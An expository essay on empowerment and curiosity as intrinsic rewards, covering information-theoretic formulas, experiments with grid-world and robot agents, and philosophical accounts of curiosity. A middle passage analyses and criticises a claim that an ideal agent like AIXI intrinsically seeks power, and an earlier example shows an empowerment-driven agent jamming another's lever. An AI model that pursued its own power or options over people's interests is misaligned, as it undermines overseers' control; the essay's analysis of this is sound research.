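The capacity of a communication channel is the largest mutual information between what goes in and what comes out, over all possible ways of choosing the input. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel whose input is the agent's action A and whose output is the state S′ that it senses next:

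E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), taken over all action probabilities p(a | s)

Here s is the agent's current state. Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it does. Someone who always leaves a building by the same door has as much empowerment as a neighbour who varies the route. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" of its body. Belikov points out that an agent therefore can't raise a state's empowerment by choosing better actions there, although it can learn to visit states with more.

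We can look further ahead by letting A be a sequence of n actions and S′ the state after the last of them. Suppose an agent on an open grid moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. One move can take it to four cells, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. There are 16 sequences of two moves, but they lead to only nine different cells, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

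We can write the mutual information in two ways:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

In the first equation, H(S′ | s) is high when many different states could come next, and H(S′ | A, s) is the variety that remains once we know the action. The agent therefore gets credit for the variety of outcomes, minus the part due to chance. In the second equation, H(A | s) is high when the agent varies its actions, and H(A | S′, s) is the uncertainty about which action it took once we know the next state. The agent therefore gets credit for varying its actions, as long as each can be identified from its result.

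The mutual information between the agent's action and the next state has to be conditional on the current state. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions carry a lot of information about which room it is in, but only because it has a habit in each room, and I(A; S′ | s) is close to zero.

The maximum matters when some actions duplicate others. If two of the four doors in Room D led to the same place, an agent choosing doors at random would arrive there half the time, and the mutual information would be 1.5 bits. An agent that reached each of the three places equally often would raise this to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the empowerment.

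### Empowerment in the four rooms

| Quantity, in bits | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of outcomes, H(S′ given s) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Variety due to chance, H(S′ given A and s) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Empowerment, agent with no memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

These figures are based on how the rooms actually behave, so the symbol in Room C counts as fixed even before the agent has seen it. If we used the agent's beliefs instead, both kinds of variety in Room C would be 1 bit on the first look, and the difference would still be 0. A button that made the coin in Room B flip again wouldn't raise the difference either, because the agent couldn't choose how the coin landed.

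Room D is the only room where the agent has any empowerment, and prediction error, learning progress, compression progress and information gain were all zero there.

### The case for a fact about the world

If we erase the agent's memory, the four doors in Room D still lead to four places, so the agent's empowerment there is still 2 bits. If we brick up two of the doors, its empowerment falls to 1 bit, even if it still believes it has four ways out. By the dependence test, empowerment is therefore a fact about the environment. Each of the other five signals changed in at least one of the four rooms when the agent lost its memory.

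Latyshev and Panov classify empowerment under "environment morphology", apart from rewards for a model's errors or improvements. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, likewise distinguish motivations that compare new experience with old from those that depend only on what the agent could do next. An agent's possible futures depend on where it is and how its environment works, not on how it got there.

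If empowerment is about the world, an agent should be able to raise it by changing the world, and Salge and colleagues showed that it can. They put an agent in a simulated world of blocks, similar to Minecraft, and let it rearrange its surroundings to increase its empowerment. Agents with different bodies built noticeably different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agent acted to survive and also made the world more accessible to itself. The researchers gave the agent an exact model of its surroundings, so it wasn't rebuilding them to learn.

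### Whose sensors, and whose hands?

However, empowerment depends on what the agent can perceive as well as on the environment. Klyubin and his co-authors deliberately excluded a "god's eye view" of the agent's influence. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it. Similarly, turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right, unless the person can feel which hand moved as well as see the book.

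According to Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), empowerment measures both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. A blindfolded agent in Room D that can't tell the four places apart has an empowerment of 0, even though it still ends up in different places. An agent that can't open doors also has an empowerment of 0 there. An agent can therefore gain empowerment by going somewhere else or by getting better sensors or limbs.

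Empowerment in its usual form depends on the agent's body and surroundings, but not on what the agent believes. We have been counting the body, including its eyes and hands, as part of the environment. Similarly, whether a shelf is within someone's reach depends on the height of the shelf and the length of the person's arm, but not on the person's beliefs. Prediction error, by contrast, depends partly on the agent's model.

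Klyubin and his colleagues allow one variation in which empowerment also depends on the agent's mind. The channel's output can include the agent's later memory as well as its sensors. Under that definition, an agent that can't form memories may have less empowerment than one that can, even if they have identical bodies and are in the same room.

### An agent that doesn't know its own options

A more serious difficulty is that something has to calculate empowerment before an agent can be rewarded for it, and the agent usually has to do this from its own model. *Keep Your Options Open* distinguishes "objective" empowerment, which uses the full state of the world, from "subjective" empowerment, which uses only what the agent has observed. The two are equal if the agent can observe the full state.

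The empowerment an agent calculates can be very different from what the environment allows if its sensors don't tell it what state it is starting from. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an infinite grid that senses its coordinates after each move. If it knows where it started, its four moves lead to four predictable readings, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it started, it can't predict the reading after any move, so it calculates its empowerment as zero.

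The same thing happens in Room D if the agent has no guidebook and knows only that the four doors lead to four different places. As far as it can tell, each place is equally likely to be behind any door, so it calculates its empowerment as 0. After trying one door, it can choose between going to that place and going somewhere else, so its calculated empowerment rises to 1 bit. It rises to 1.58 bits after two doors. After three, the agent can work out the fourth by elimination, and its calculated empowerment reaches 2 bits, although the doors haven't changed.

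An agent that pursued only its own estimate of empowerment might never enter Room D. It would see nothing to gain there, because a room it doesn't understand looks the same to it as a random one. Salge and colleagues note that an agent will avoid a region that seems noisy, even if the apparent noise comes from its own ignorance and exploring would give it more control in the long run.

### Estimating empowerment with an inverse model

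Exact calculation is also slow, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. Many designers therefore estimate empowerment with an inverse model, like the one in the intrinsic curiosity module. Belikov derives the resulting reward as follows:

1. For an agent with policy π, the expression H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s) is the average of log p(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s). Here p(a | s, s′) is the true probability that action a caused the change from s to s′. This average can't exceed the empowerment, because π may not be the best way to choose actions.
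2. The agent doesn't know p(a | s, s′), so it trains an inverse model q(a | s, s′) to approximate it.
3. Since log p = log q + log (p/q), and the average of log (p/q) is a KL divergence,

   I(A; S′ | s) = E[log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)] + E[D(p ‖ q)]

4. A divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

   E[log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)] ≤ I(A; S′ | s) ≤ E(s)

The agent's reward for each step is then

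r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

Suppose the agent in Room D picks each door with a probability of 1/4. Before training, its inverse model also gives each door a probability of 1/4, whatever place the agent has reached, so the reward is log₂ (1/4) − log₂ (1/4) = 0. The reward rises to 1 bit when the model gives the correct door a probability of 1/2, and to 2 bits when it gives that door a probability of 1. If the model gives the correct door a probability of only 1/16, the reward is −2 bits, although empowerment is never negative.

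Resetting the inverse model would bring the reward back to 0, so the dependence test gives a different result from before. Designers set out to measure something about the world and the agent's body, but the reward the agent receives also depends on how well its model fits them and on the agent's habits. An agent that always uses one door gets 0 however good its model is.

Defenders of the world-directed view can reply that an imperfect estimate of empowerment still measures what the environment allows, just as an imperfect thermometer still measures temperature. This is reasonable if the estimates are good, and there is some evidence that they can be. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) compared this kind of bound, estimated from images of 20 × 20 pixels, with exact calculations in static environments of up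 to 400 states. The two maps of empowerment matched and had peaks in the same places, so an agent would behave the same way with either. But this supports the reply only for a model that has finished learning. While the model is still learning, a rise in the reward may mean only that the agent has discovered options it already had.

### Rewarding an agent for moving its surroundings

The methods so far measure influence on everything the agent senses, which includes its own body. A robot arm can have plenty of empowerment just by waving about. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, avoided this by dividing the state in two. The agent state Sᵃ is the position of the robot's gripper, and the surrounding state Sˢ is the position of an object on the table. The reward is the mutual information between them:

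r = I(Sᵃ; Sˢ)

A neural network estimates this by learning to distinguish pairs of positions that occurred at the same moment from pairs shuffled across time. Zhao and colleagues took the idea from psychological work on self-consciousness, but the robot's designers, rather than the robot itself, decide which variables belong to it and which belong to the world. The robot's variables describe its body, not its beliefs.

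With no reward for any task, the simulated arm learned to push an object, slide it in different directions and pick it up. A comparison arm that was rewarded for bringing its gripper close to the object barely touched it. When the researchers added the new reward to a system that already had a task reward and a reward for reaching chosen goals, the success rate rose from 21% to 95% for pushing an object to a target, and from 4% to 49% for picking it up and placing it.

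Zhao and colleagues prove that their reward equals the mutual information between actions and surroundings if each action corresponds to exactly one agent state and the mapping is smooth. But they leave out the maximum over ways of acting, so the reward measures the control the agent exercises, not the control available to it. In one recorded attempt, the reward peaked as the gripper quickly lifted a cube and fell almost to zero while the gripper held the cube still. An arm holding a cube can move it anywhere, so the arm's empowerment over the cube should be high at that moment.

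Mutual information is also symmetric, so by itself it can't distinguish influencing something from being influenced by it. A sleeping passenger and a suitcase on the same train have closely related positions, but neither controls the other. The condition that actions determine the agent state rules this case out, but a robot in a less orderly setting might not meet that condition. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some settings have no clear division between agent and surroundings, and say new methods would then be needed to find one.

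### Control that belongs to somebody else

Empowerment counts control even when it doesn't benefit the agent, so a reward for control isn't necessarily about the agent. Klyubin and his colleagues imagine a creature that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash of light. Because its eyes can detect the flash, this ability adds to its empowerment even if the flash is of no use to the creature.

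The agent that receives the reward also doesn't have to be the one whose options the formula counts. Suppose a caretaker holds the keys to Room D and gets a reward equal to the empowerment of the person inside. Unlocking two more doors raises that person's empowerment from 1 bit to 2, which increases the caretaker's reward even though the caretaker has no more options than before. This reward is about the other person's situation, much as the star critic's reward was about the panel.

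In practice, the caretaker would have to estimate what the other person can do and perceive. If the person uses a wheelchair and one of the unlocked doors opens onto a staircase, a caretaker who overlooks this will count an option the person doesn't have. The measure also gives every option equal weight, so four doors to places the person dislikes count for more than one door to the only place they want to go.

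Other agents' freedom can reduce an agent's empowerment. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* extends the calculation of empowerment to several agents moving in a continuous space. In its simulations, an agent had less empowerment when it interacted with another whose behaviour was hard to predict, and agents that maximised their own empowerment learned to avoid collisions.

We can see why in Room D. Suppose someone outside has a lever that swaps the destinations of the first two doors with each other, and does the same for the last two. If the person inside can't see or predict the lever's position, they can choose a pair of places but not which of the two they end up in, so their empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1. An agent inside the room would have a reason to jam the lever if it were rewarded for its own empowerment, but might have a reason to leave it alone if it were rewarded for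 the empowerment of the person outside.

### Combining curiosity with control

*A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) describes curiosity as a flow of information from the environment to the agent, and empowerment as a flow in the opposite direction. The paper proposes using a curious agent to train a model of its surroundings, then using that model to calculate the reward of a second agent that seeks empowerment. This would help with the unknown doors in Room D, because the curious agent would try them.

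Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested both motivations in a single agent. Their grid world contained lava, which killed the agent, and ice, on which it slipped at random. The agent started in a corner and could leave only through a gap between walls and lava. It could then reach a larger area by a short route across the ice or by a longer, safer one. The researchers compared rewards for novelty, information gain and empowerment, as well as the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment.

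Their first agent was "tabular", meaning it kept a table of how often each action had led from one state to another. It knew its position and the direction it was facing, and the researchers ran it for five rounds of 10,000 steps. With information gain as its reward, the agent explored most thoroughly but often slipped into the lava while learning about the ice. With empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died. With the sum of the two rewards, it explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death than with information gain.

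The agent had three actions (turn left, turn right and go forward), and the researchers calculated empowerment only one step ahead, so it could never exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An ordinary cell already allows that much. Once the agent had learned what its actions did in the first cell, moving could not increase its empowerment, so it stayed there. With a longer horizon, a larger open area would have higher empowerment than a corner, so this result counts against one-step empowerment more than against empowerment in general.

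The second agent used Dreamer, which learns a compressed description of the images it sees, and ran for 1 million steps. With empowerment alone, it explored all of its starting corner but still never got through the gap. Combining the rewards helped less than it had for the tabular agent. Novelty caused a new problem for this agent because its descriptions of the world kept changing as it learned, so familiar places kept registering as new.

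Mantiuk and colleagues also trained Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. They then measured how well the agents pursued extrinsic rewards in new worlds of the same kind. Novelty and information gain worked best in the predictable worlds, and empowerment worked better in the random ones. The combined rewards generally did at least as well as any single reward. Agents seeking empowerment settled in a "comfort zone" away from obstacles in predictable worlds, but kept moving in random ones to preserve their influence.

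The researchers also found that information gain made the Dreamer agents fixate on randomly moving walls, and concluded that in practice it often fails to distinguish ignorance from chance. However, the formula they used for these agents compares the model's prediction of the next state with its description of that state after seeing it. In Room B, this formula would give 1 bit at every flip, provided the description recorded how the coin landed, because the model would go from 50:50 to certainty. A knowledge-seeking agent's information gain would be 0 there, so the formula is closer to measuring surprise, and the result is weak evidence against information gain itself.

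### Would an ideal agent maximise its empowerment?

In the experiments, empowerment is something a designer adds to an agent. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, maximises a form of it without that addition. If so, such an agent would seek power both as part of its goal and as a means to later reward.

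Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of planning over every possible future. Let π* be the optimal policy and ζ the agent's prediction of what it will do. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI for the difference between the two, then derive the relation

variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)

where the sum covers the steps in the agent's horizon, and ζ is chosen to make the right-hand side as large as possible. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π*, the divergence falls to zero, and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. They present no experiments, and they assume that the agent has unlimited computing power and that the real environment is among its hypotheses.

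But learning changes only the divergence, the same kind of gap that separated the inverse model's estimate from the true value in Room D. Closing this gap makes the estimate accurate but doesn't take the agent to a state with more options.

The derivation also treats two different probabilities as equal. The formula for empowerment uses the probability that the agent took a certain action, given where it ended up. Hayashi and Takahashi replace this with the probability that the optimal policy would choose that action. An agent that likes all four places in Room D equally might choose each door with a probability of 1/4, but anyone who saw where it arrived would know for certain which door it had used.

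The paper's own appendix further weakens the claim. When the optimal policy always picks one particular action, the penalty no longer affects Self-AIXI's choices. An optimal agent needs to randomise only between equally good actions, so the penalty has little to do with what the agent ultimately seeks.

Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate intrinsic power-seeking with a choice between a region where the agent has a lot of control and one where it has little. If both yield the same short-term reward, they say, an agent interested only in extrinsic reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more control. But AIXI also considers long-term reward, so it may choose more control because its options could lead to more reward later, which is the instrumental explanation they hoped to go beyond.

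The two explanations differ when the agent must give up reward to have more control. Suppose the agent must choose permanently between Room D, where it will never receive a reward, and a room with a single action that earns a reward at every step. AIXI chooses the second room, where its empowerment is 0.

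## Whether curiosity aims at knowledge, belief or an answer

The designer of an artificial agent can look up the formula for its reward. Nobody can do this for an animal, so philosophers infer what a curious animal wants from how it behaves. A lost bee, for example, flies in loops until it spots its hive. It might want to know where the hive is, to have some belief about where it is, or to get an answer to a question about the landscape. A desire for knowledge or belief seems to be about the bee's own mind, while a question about the hive seems to be about the world.

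Behaviour rarely shows whether curiosity aims at knowledge, belief or an answer, because a successful search usually gives the animal all three. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes an experiment by Hsee and Ruan in which people waited in a room with 30 pens. The ten pens with red stickers always gave a mildly painful shock when clicked, the ten with green stickers never did, and some of the ten with yellow stickers did. In four minutes, people clicked an average of 4.2 yellow pens, 1.7 green ones and 1.0 red ones. They risked pain to find out something useless, which is good evidence that curiosity doesn't need a practical benefit. But clicking a yellow pen gave them knowledge, a belief and an answer at once.

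### Wanting to know and having a question

The traditional view is that curiosity is a desire to know something. Taken literally, this means a curious creature thinks about its own knowledge and wants more of it. It is doubtful that a bee can do this, since researchers still disagree about whether even monkeys can think about states of mind. Yet curiosity seems to be common among animals. Nagel cites rats that had gone 24 hours without food but explored the fresh bedding in their cage before eating. Octopuses handled plastic toys as often when full as when hungry, so they probably weren't mistaking the toys for food.

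In 2010, the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb held that knowledge is what satisfies curiosity. Knowledge is a state of the curious person, but on his view someone can be curious without thinking about that state. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) quotes his remark that "curiosity requires you to conceive only of everything your questions are about". In the paper's example, a reader who wonders how some dark fluid ended up on a wall has to think about the fluid and the wall, but not about herself.

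Jane Friedman (2013) and Peter Carruthers (2018) also held that the content of curiosity, meaning what it is directed at, is a question. If a bee believes that the hive is behind the oak, the content of its belief is a statement. If it is curious where the hive is, the content is a question with a set of possible answers, and its curiosity drives it to do things that settle on one of them. Carruthers compared this with fear. Running away usually makes an animal safe, but a frightened animal can run without any thought of safety. Similarly, evolution and experience have shaped curious animals to approach, look and sniff in ways that usually lead to knowledge, and the animals don't have to represent knowledge as their goal.

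A creature's curiosity can therefore be about the world in one sense and about its mind in another. The bee may be thinking only about the hive, but satisfying its curiosity requires a change in its own cognitive state, without any change to the hive.

Smith (2025), in *Curiosity and Mental Search*, questions whether that change has to be a gain in knowledge. She argues that we are often curious about things we already know, and that this curiosity helps us retrieve them from memory. If someone already knows an actor's name but is trying to remember it, recalling it satisfies her curiosity without giving her new knowledge. Defenders of the knowledge view could reply that she doesn't fully know the name until she can recall it, but then they need a stricter definition of knowledge than the everyday one.

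### Signals that something is unknown

The question view has trouble explaining how an animal gets better at investigating. An animal can learn new ways of finding food because eating is pleasant when it is hungry. Similarly, a curious animal can learn new ways of finding things out only if learning is also rewarding, so something in the animal must register that it has learned. Carruthers accepted this in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024) and proposed that signals meaning "not known" and "learning is happening" produce and sustain curiosity.

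Carruthers explained the first signal with a standard type of model of how brains recognise things. Suppose a cat sees an unfamiliar mechanical toy. Groups of neurons that stand for "mouse", "ball" and so on become more active as evidence comes in, and each group inhibits the others. Normally, the cat acts on the first group to reach a threshold, pouncing on a mouse or patting a ball. Carruthers added a group that becomes more active when the others fail. If this group reaches the threshold first, the cat approaches the toy cautiously and investigates. The extra group also explains why curiosity can start almost at once, without waiting for every attempt at recognition to fail. A similar model, with a separate group for "not a word", successfully describes how people decide whether a string of letters is a word.

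Carruthers calls this "model-free metacognition". Metacognition is cognition about cognition, and "model-free" here means that the animal has no model of its own mind. It may still plan with a model of the world, unlike a model-free agent in reinforcement learning. The signal represents ignorance much as a dashboard warning light represents an empty fuel tank. The light comes on because the tank is empty, and it makes the driver look for a petrol station, but it doesn't require a concept of fuel.

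Proust (2019) defends a similar idea, which she calls "procedural" metacognition. She argues that animals can pursue informational goals and keep track of them reliably without representing their mental states as mental states. Goupil and Proust (2023) describe curiosity as a metacognitive feeling. On their account, the animal gets signals that it needs information, and these produce the feeling, which drives its behaviour. Carruthers accepts that there are such signals but doubts that the feelings are as widespread as curiosity. He thinks the feelings help to explain how people report their curiosity rather than how curiosity works.

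In his latest account, *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers drops the questions as well. One reason is that animals learn about their surroundings gradually, and their interest fades gradually. If a young rat's curiosity consisted of the question "What is near here?", a single landmark would answer it, and the rat would stop exploring. A more elaborate question, such as what the main landmarks are and whether the rat knows enough of them to find its way, would allow partial answers, but a rat's brain is less likely to contain anything so complicated.

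Another reason is that animals weigh curiosity against other motives. Someone who is curious what a bear will do may also be afraid of it, and has to choose between staying and running. Fear makes the bear's approach seem bad, but a question doesn't seem good or bad in a way the person could weigh against that. They could instead weigh the value of having the answer, but that would require thoughts about their own knowledge, which the question view was meant to avoid.

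In the new account, a signal of ignorance automatically prompts actions such as approaching, sniffing and looking, and the rat finds those actions attractive. If it learns something, it gets a reward, which makes the actions more attractive next time. As the rat gets to know its surroundings, the signal weakens and so does the urge to explore. On this account, the rat's curiosity is about its own possible movements and their likely consequences, rather than the layout of the maze or its knowledge of that layout.

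### Nagel's argument from reinforcement learning

Jennifer Nagel defends the older view that curiosity is an intrinsic desire for knowledge, but she doesn't claim that curious animals think about knowledge. She takes knowledge to be a "factive" mental state, one that exists only if its content is true. A bee can wrongly believe that its hive is behind the oak, but it can't know this unless the hive is there. If a beekeeper moves the hive, the bee loses that knowledge although nothing in its brain changes. By the dependence test, a reward for knowledge would therefore be about a relation between the mind and the world, while a reward for belief would be about the mind alone.

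Nagel's argument has six steps:

1. Reinforcement learning corrects an agent's predictions. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It might have won an early game by luck after overrating a move, but it would have lowered its estimate when the move failed against slightly different play.
2. Some of the estimates that survive do so because they are true. If AlphaZero ranks a move as the best in a certain position, and it really is the best in that position and in those the program treats as similar, the truth of the ranking explains why the program still has it. Nagel counts this as knowledge.
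3. An agent can therefore gain knowledge without being curious, since AlphaZero was rewarded only for the results of its games.
4. This works well in chess because the players can see the whole board and a game lasts only about 40 moves a side. In nature, much of the environment is hidden and rewards such as food are rare. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, failed to score a single point in *Montezuma's Revenge* after a million rounds of training, while an average person scores about 4,700.
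5. A reward for surprise helps in such environments. It sends the agent to places where its predictions fail, and learning then corrects the predictions, so the agent has to look elsewhere for more surprise. The two processes work against each other, which speeds up learning.
6. Creatures like us learn when events violate our expectations, so surprise usually marks a gain in knowledge. Natural selection favoured animals that find surprise rewarding because they acquire knowledge faster.

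Nagel concludes that curiosity aims at gaining knowledge and that surprise is only a proxy for this. She makes the same distinction for thirst. Neurons in the forebrain respond to the concentration of ions around them, but the function of thirst is to keep the whole body's fluids in balance. In some diseases, the local ion concentration can be a poor guide to that balance. Similarly, an illusion can surprise an animal but leave it with a false belief instead of knowledge. Baldassarre described the brain as directly detecting its level of knowledge. Nagel corrects this description, arguing that the brain strictly detects surprise, which is usually a sign that knowledge has changed.

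The argument also needs an explanation of why knowledge with no immediate use should help an animal survive. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, points out that an animal's environment has a causal structure, so many things it can observe are eventually connected with food, danger or mates. An animal that explores before it is hungry can use what it has learned when it needs to eat.

The first five steps make a good case that surprise-seeking can speed up learning. The sixth depends on what "surprise" means. By the usual formula for prediction error, random static on a television screen is very surprising. Nagel says static is unsurprising because a viewer has no particular expectations about it. But the agent in Room C has no particular expectation about the symbol either, since it thinks a star and a circle are equally likely. Its first look therefore gives it knowledge without violating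 any expectation. The formula rewards that look, but it rewards every coin flip in Room B just as much.

Nagel does explain why people aren't constantly tempted to flip coins. An agent that wants as much surprise as possible in the long run should prefer discoveries that create new expectations, because events can violate those later. Someone who finds out that a yellow pen gives shocks, for example, will be surprised if it stops. This is a reasonable account of the pens, but it doesn't explain Room C, because the symbol there never changes and learning it can't lead to future surprise.

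Nagel identifies curiosity's target by asking what surprise-seeking is for, and she answers that it helps animals gain knowledge. A deeper difficulty is that knowledge itself helps animals survive and reproduce, so the same reasoning could make fitness the target. Nagel could stop at knowledge because it explains how surprise-seeking helps, just as fluid balance explains how drinking helps. Even so, this explains only what the reward is for, and the reward still responds to the mismatch between the animal's expectations and events.

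### Would any belief do?

According to Nagel, Carruthers wavers over what satisfies curiosity. In one passage of his second account, he says that the agent must come to know a fact that answers its question for curiosity to be satisfied in the way it evolved to be. In another, he says that a belief that answers the question ends and rewards curiosity, and that curiosity's adaptive function is also to acquire such a belief.

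Nagel objects that a false answer is still an answer. If the cat wrongly decides that the toy is a mouse, it stops hesitating and its curiosity goes away. A drive aimed only at belief would make animals more decisive without making them more likely to be right. Acting boldly on a false belief can be worse than hesitating, so it is hard to see why evolution would favour such a drive.

We can distinguish the possible aims in Room C by imagining that a prankster covers the panel with a card that looks exactly like it. Suppose the symbol underneath is a star.

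| What the agent sees | Does it get a belief? | A true belief? | Knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A card with a circle | Yes | No | No |
| A card that happens to have a star | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last case, the belief is true only by luck, because the prankster could just as easily have chosen the other card. But the agent can't tell the cases apart. In each one, it goes from 50:50 to certainty, so a reward for information gain would be 1 bit. Nagel's objection therefore shows that this reward would be useless, or even harmful, if an animal's beliefs weren't usually right. It doesn't show that the animal's brain computes a different reward for knowledge.

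Nagel suggests Carruthers could reply that natural selection has already made it likely that looking at things and handling them will improve an animal's judgement. If so, an animal that aims only to settle a question will usually end up with knowledge, and curiosity can be useful without distinguishing knowledge from belief.

*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* goes further, and Carruthers now accepts that curiosity aims at knowledge in an "anodyne" sense, because knowledge is its function and what ends it. But he adds that the function of hunger is to get nutrients, and a hungry animal doesn't have to represent nutrients. It may just have an urge to eat the thing in front of it. He aims this reply at the knowledge view in general, and it works against anyone who thinks that curious animals must have a concept of knowledge. Nagel doesn't think so, so the two now agree on most of what matters.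 The card with the circle is still a problem for Carruthers's claim that knowledge ends curiosity, since a false belief can end it too.

Carruthers and Nagel disagree more clearly about what starts curiosity. In Carruthers's second account, curiosity almost always begins with a failed prediction, and the animal's ignorance must also seem relevant to its goals or long-standing interests. Nagel replies that hungry rats search their bedding before anything unexpected has turned up. Someone who has promised not to open an envelope may become more curious about it every day, although it looks the same. The people who clicked yellow pens presumably had no long-standing interest in pens.

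The motoric theory can explain the rats' behavior by treating exploration as attractive from birth. Carruthers admits that curiosity without an outside trigger is harder to explain. He suggests that the brain constantly evaluates half-formed ideas for relevance, as it seems to do when the mind wanders, and that a signal of ignorance about one of those ideas could then start a search.

### My desire and a desire about me

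Satisfying curiosity feels good, which is one reason for thinking that curiosity is about oneself. Butler answered a similar argument in sermons published in 1726. Some of his contemporaries thought that all action was selfish because people enjoy getting what they want. Butler pointed out that every desire, like the pleasure of fulfilling it, belongs to the person who has it. If this were enough to make a desire selfish, all desires would be selfish by definition, and the word would no longer distinguish a miser from a philanthropist.

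He also argued that the pleasure usually depends on wanting something else first. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because we have an appetite for food. In the same way, finding out how a detective story ends pleases only someone who was curious about the ending, so the pleasure can't be all she wanted.

Butler's argument has limits, since some pleasures, such as an unexpected pleasant smell, don't depend on an earlier desire. It shows that we can't infer that a desire is about the person who has it, but it doesn't settle whether curiosity is about the curious person. That depends on what the desire is for. Suppose one parent wants a missing child to be safe, and another wants to know whether the child is safe. Both desires belong to the parents, but only the second is about the parent's own knowledge, and bad news could satisfy it.

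*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes human curiosity as an urge to investigate that is connected to a general system of desire and pleasure. On this account, people steer towards the enjoyment they expect to feel as well as towards states of the world that they want.

If this means that people want answers only for the sake of enjoyment, Butler's argument is a good reply. A weaker version is more plausible, in which the pleasure of an answer trains the brain to search again, and the prospect of pleasure helps someone decide whether to search. Nagel describes brain scans that fit this version. The same brain regions were active when researchers offered people the answer to a trivia question or the secret of a magic trick as when they offered hungry people a snack. People would also risk an electric shock to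 satisfy either curiosity or hunger. But this doesn't show that pleasure is the object of curiosity, because hunger activates the same regions and its object is food.

The supplement's main claim is that an artificial mind could investigate its surroundings without any such pleasure, by calculating the value of information. This is how much knowing something would improve the results of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent in Room C gets 10 points if it names the symbol correctly. Guessing would earn it 5 points on average and looking first would earn it 10, so the information is worth 5 points. If its score doesn't depend on the symbol, the information is worth nothing. A critic that rewards learning would reward looking in both cases.

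Some information, such as why a patch of ground looks odd, turns out to be useful in ways nobody could have predicted. According to the supplement, a capable agent could learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to be worth checking and set aside time for them. Such an agent would see no point in making itself enjoy discovery, just as people don't wish for a drug that makes opening car doors delightful. The supplement describes this as the most likely way for a superintelligent AI to work, but not a certain one.

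An agent that explores by calculating what information is worth seeks knowledge only as a means, so it lacks the intrinsic desire for knowledge that Nagel describes. MuZero's failure in *Montezuma's Revenge* isn't evidence against such an agent, because MuZero had neither that desire nor a way to calculate the value of information. The failure shows that an agent needs some good reason to explore, but not which reason is best.

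### Which agents represent their own ignorance?

A model-free agent rewarded for prediction error comes closest to Nagel's surprise-seeking animals. It chooses actions using only learned values, which reflect how rewarding each action has been but not why. After it has learned everything about a room, it may keep returning until enough unsurprising visits have lowered the value of going there. Its error signal could count as representing ignorance by Carruthers's modest standard, but the signal comes only after the event, so the agent doesn't represent its ignorance before it acts.

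A planner that predicts its own future beliefs does represent what it believes. The knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues, for example, works out before entering Room C that seeing either symbol there would make it certain, whereas no coin flip in Room B would change its beliefs about the coin. It therefore chooses Room C. An agent can be uncertain without representing its uncertainty, just as it can be hot without measuring its temperature, but this planner has to use its present and future beliefs to make its choice.

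Such a planner also can't set out to convince itself of a particular answer by looking. It thinks there is a 50% chance that it will become certain of a star and a 50% chance that it will become certain of a circle, in which case its probability for a star will fall to 0. The average of its future probabilities for a star is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

which is what it believes already. This partly answers Nagel's worry about aiming at mere belief. As far as the planner can tell, whatever it comes to believe by looking will be true. It can still be wrong about this, as it would be if it didn't know about the prankster's cards.

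Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), gave an agent an explicit model of its own errors. Their agent was a sphere with a camera in a simulated room 10 metres square. It could turn, move around and push objects that were in view and within 2 metres. One network, the world model, learned to predict how actions and images were related. In the main version, it was an inverse model that guessed the agent's action from a sequence of images. A second network, the self-model, learned to predict how badly the world model would do. For each action a that the agent might take, it gave a probability pᵢ(c) that the world model's error would be c after i steps. The agent scored the action by adding up the expected errors over the next T steps:

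score(a) = Σᵢ Σ_c c × pᵢ(c)

It then chose actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher scores.

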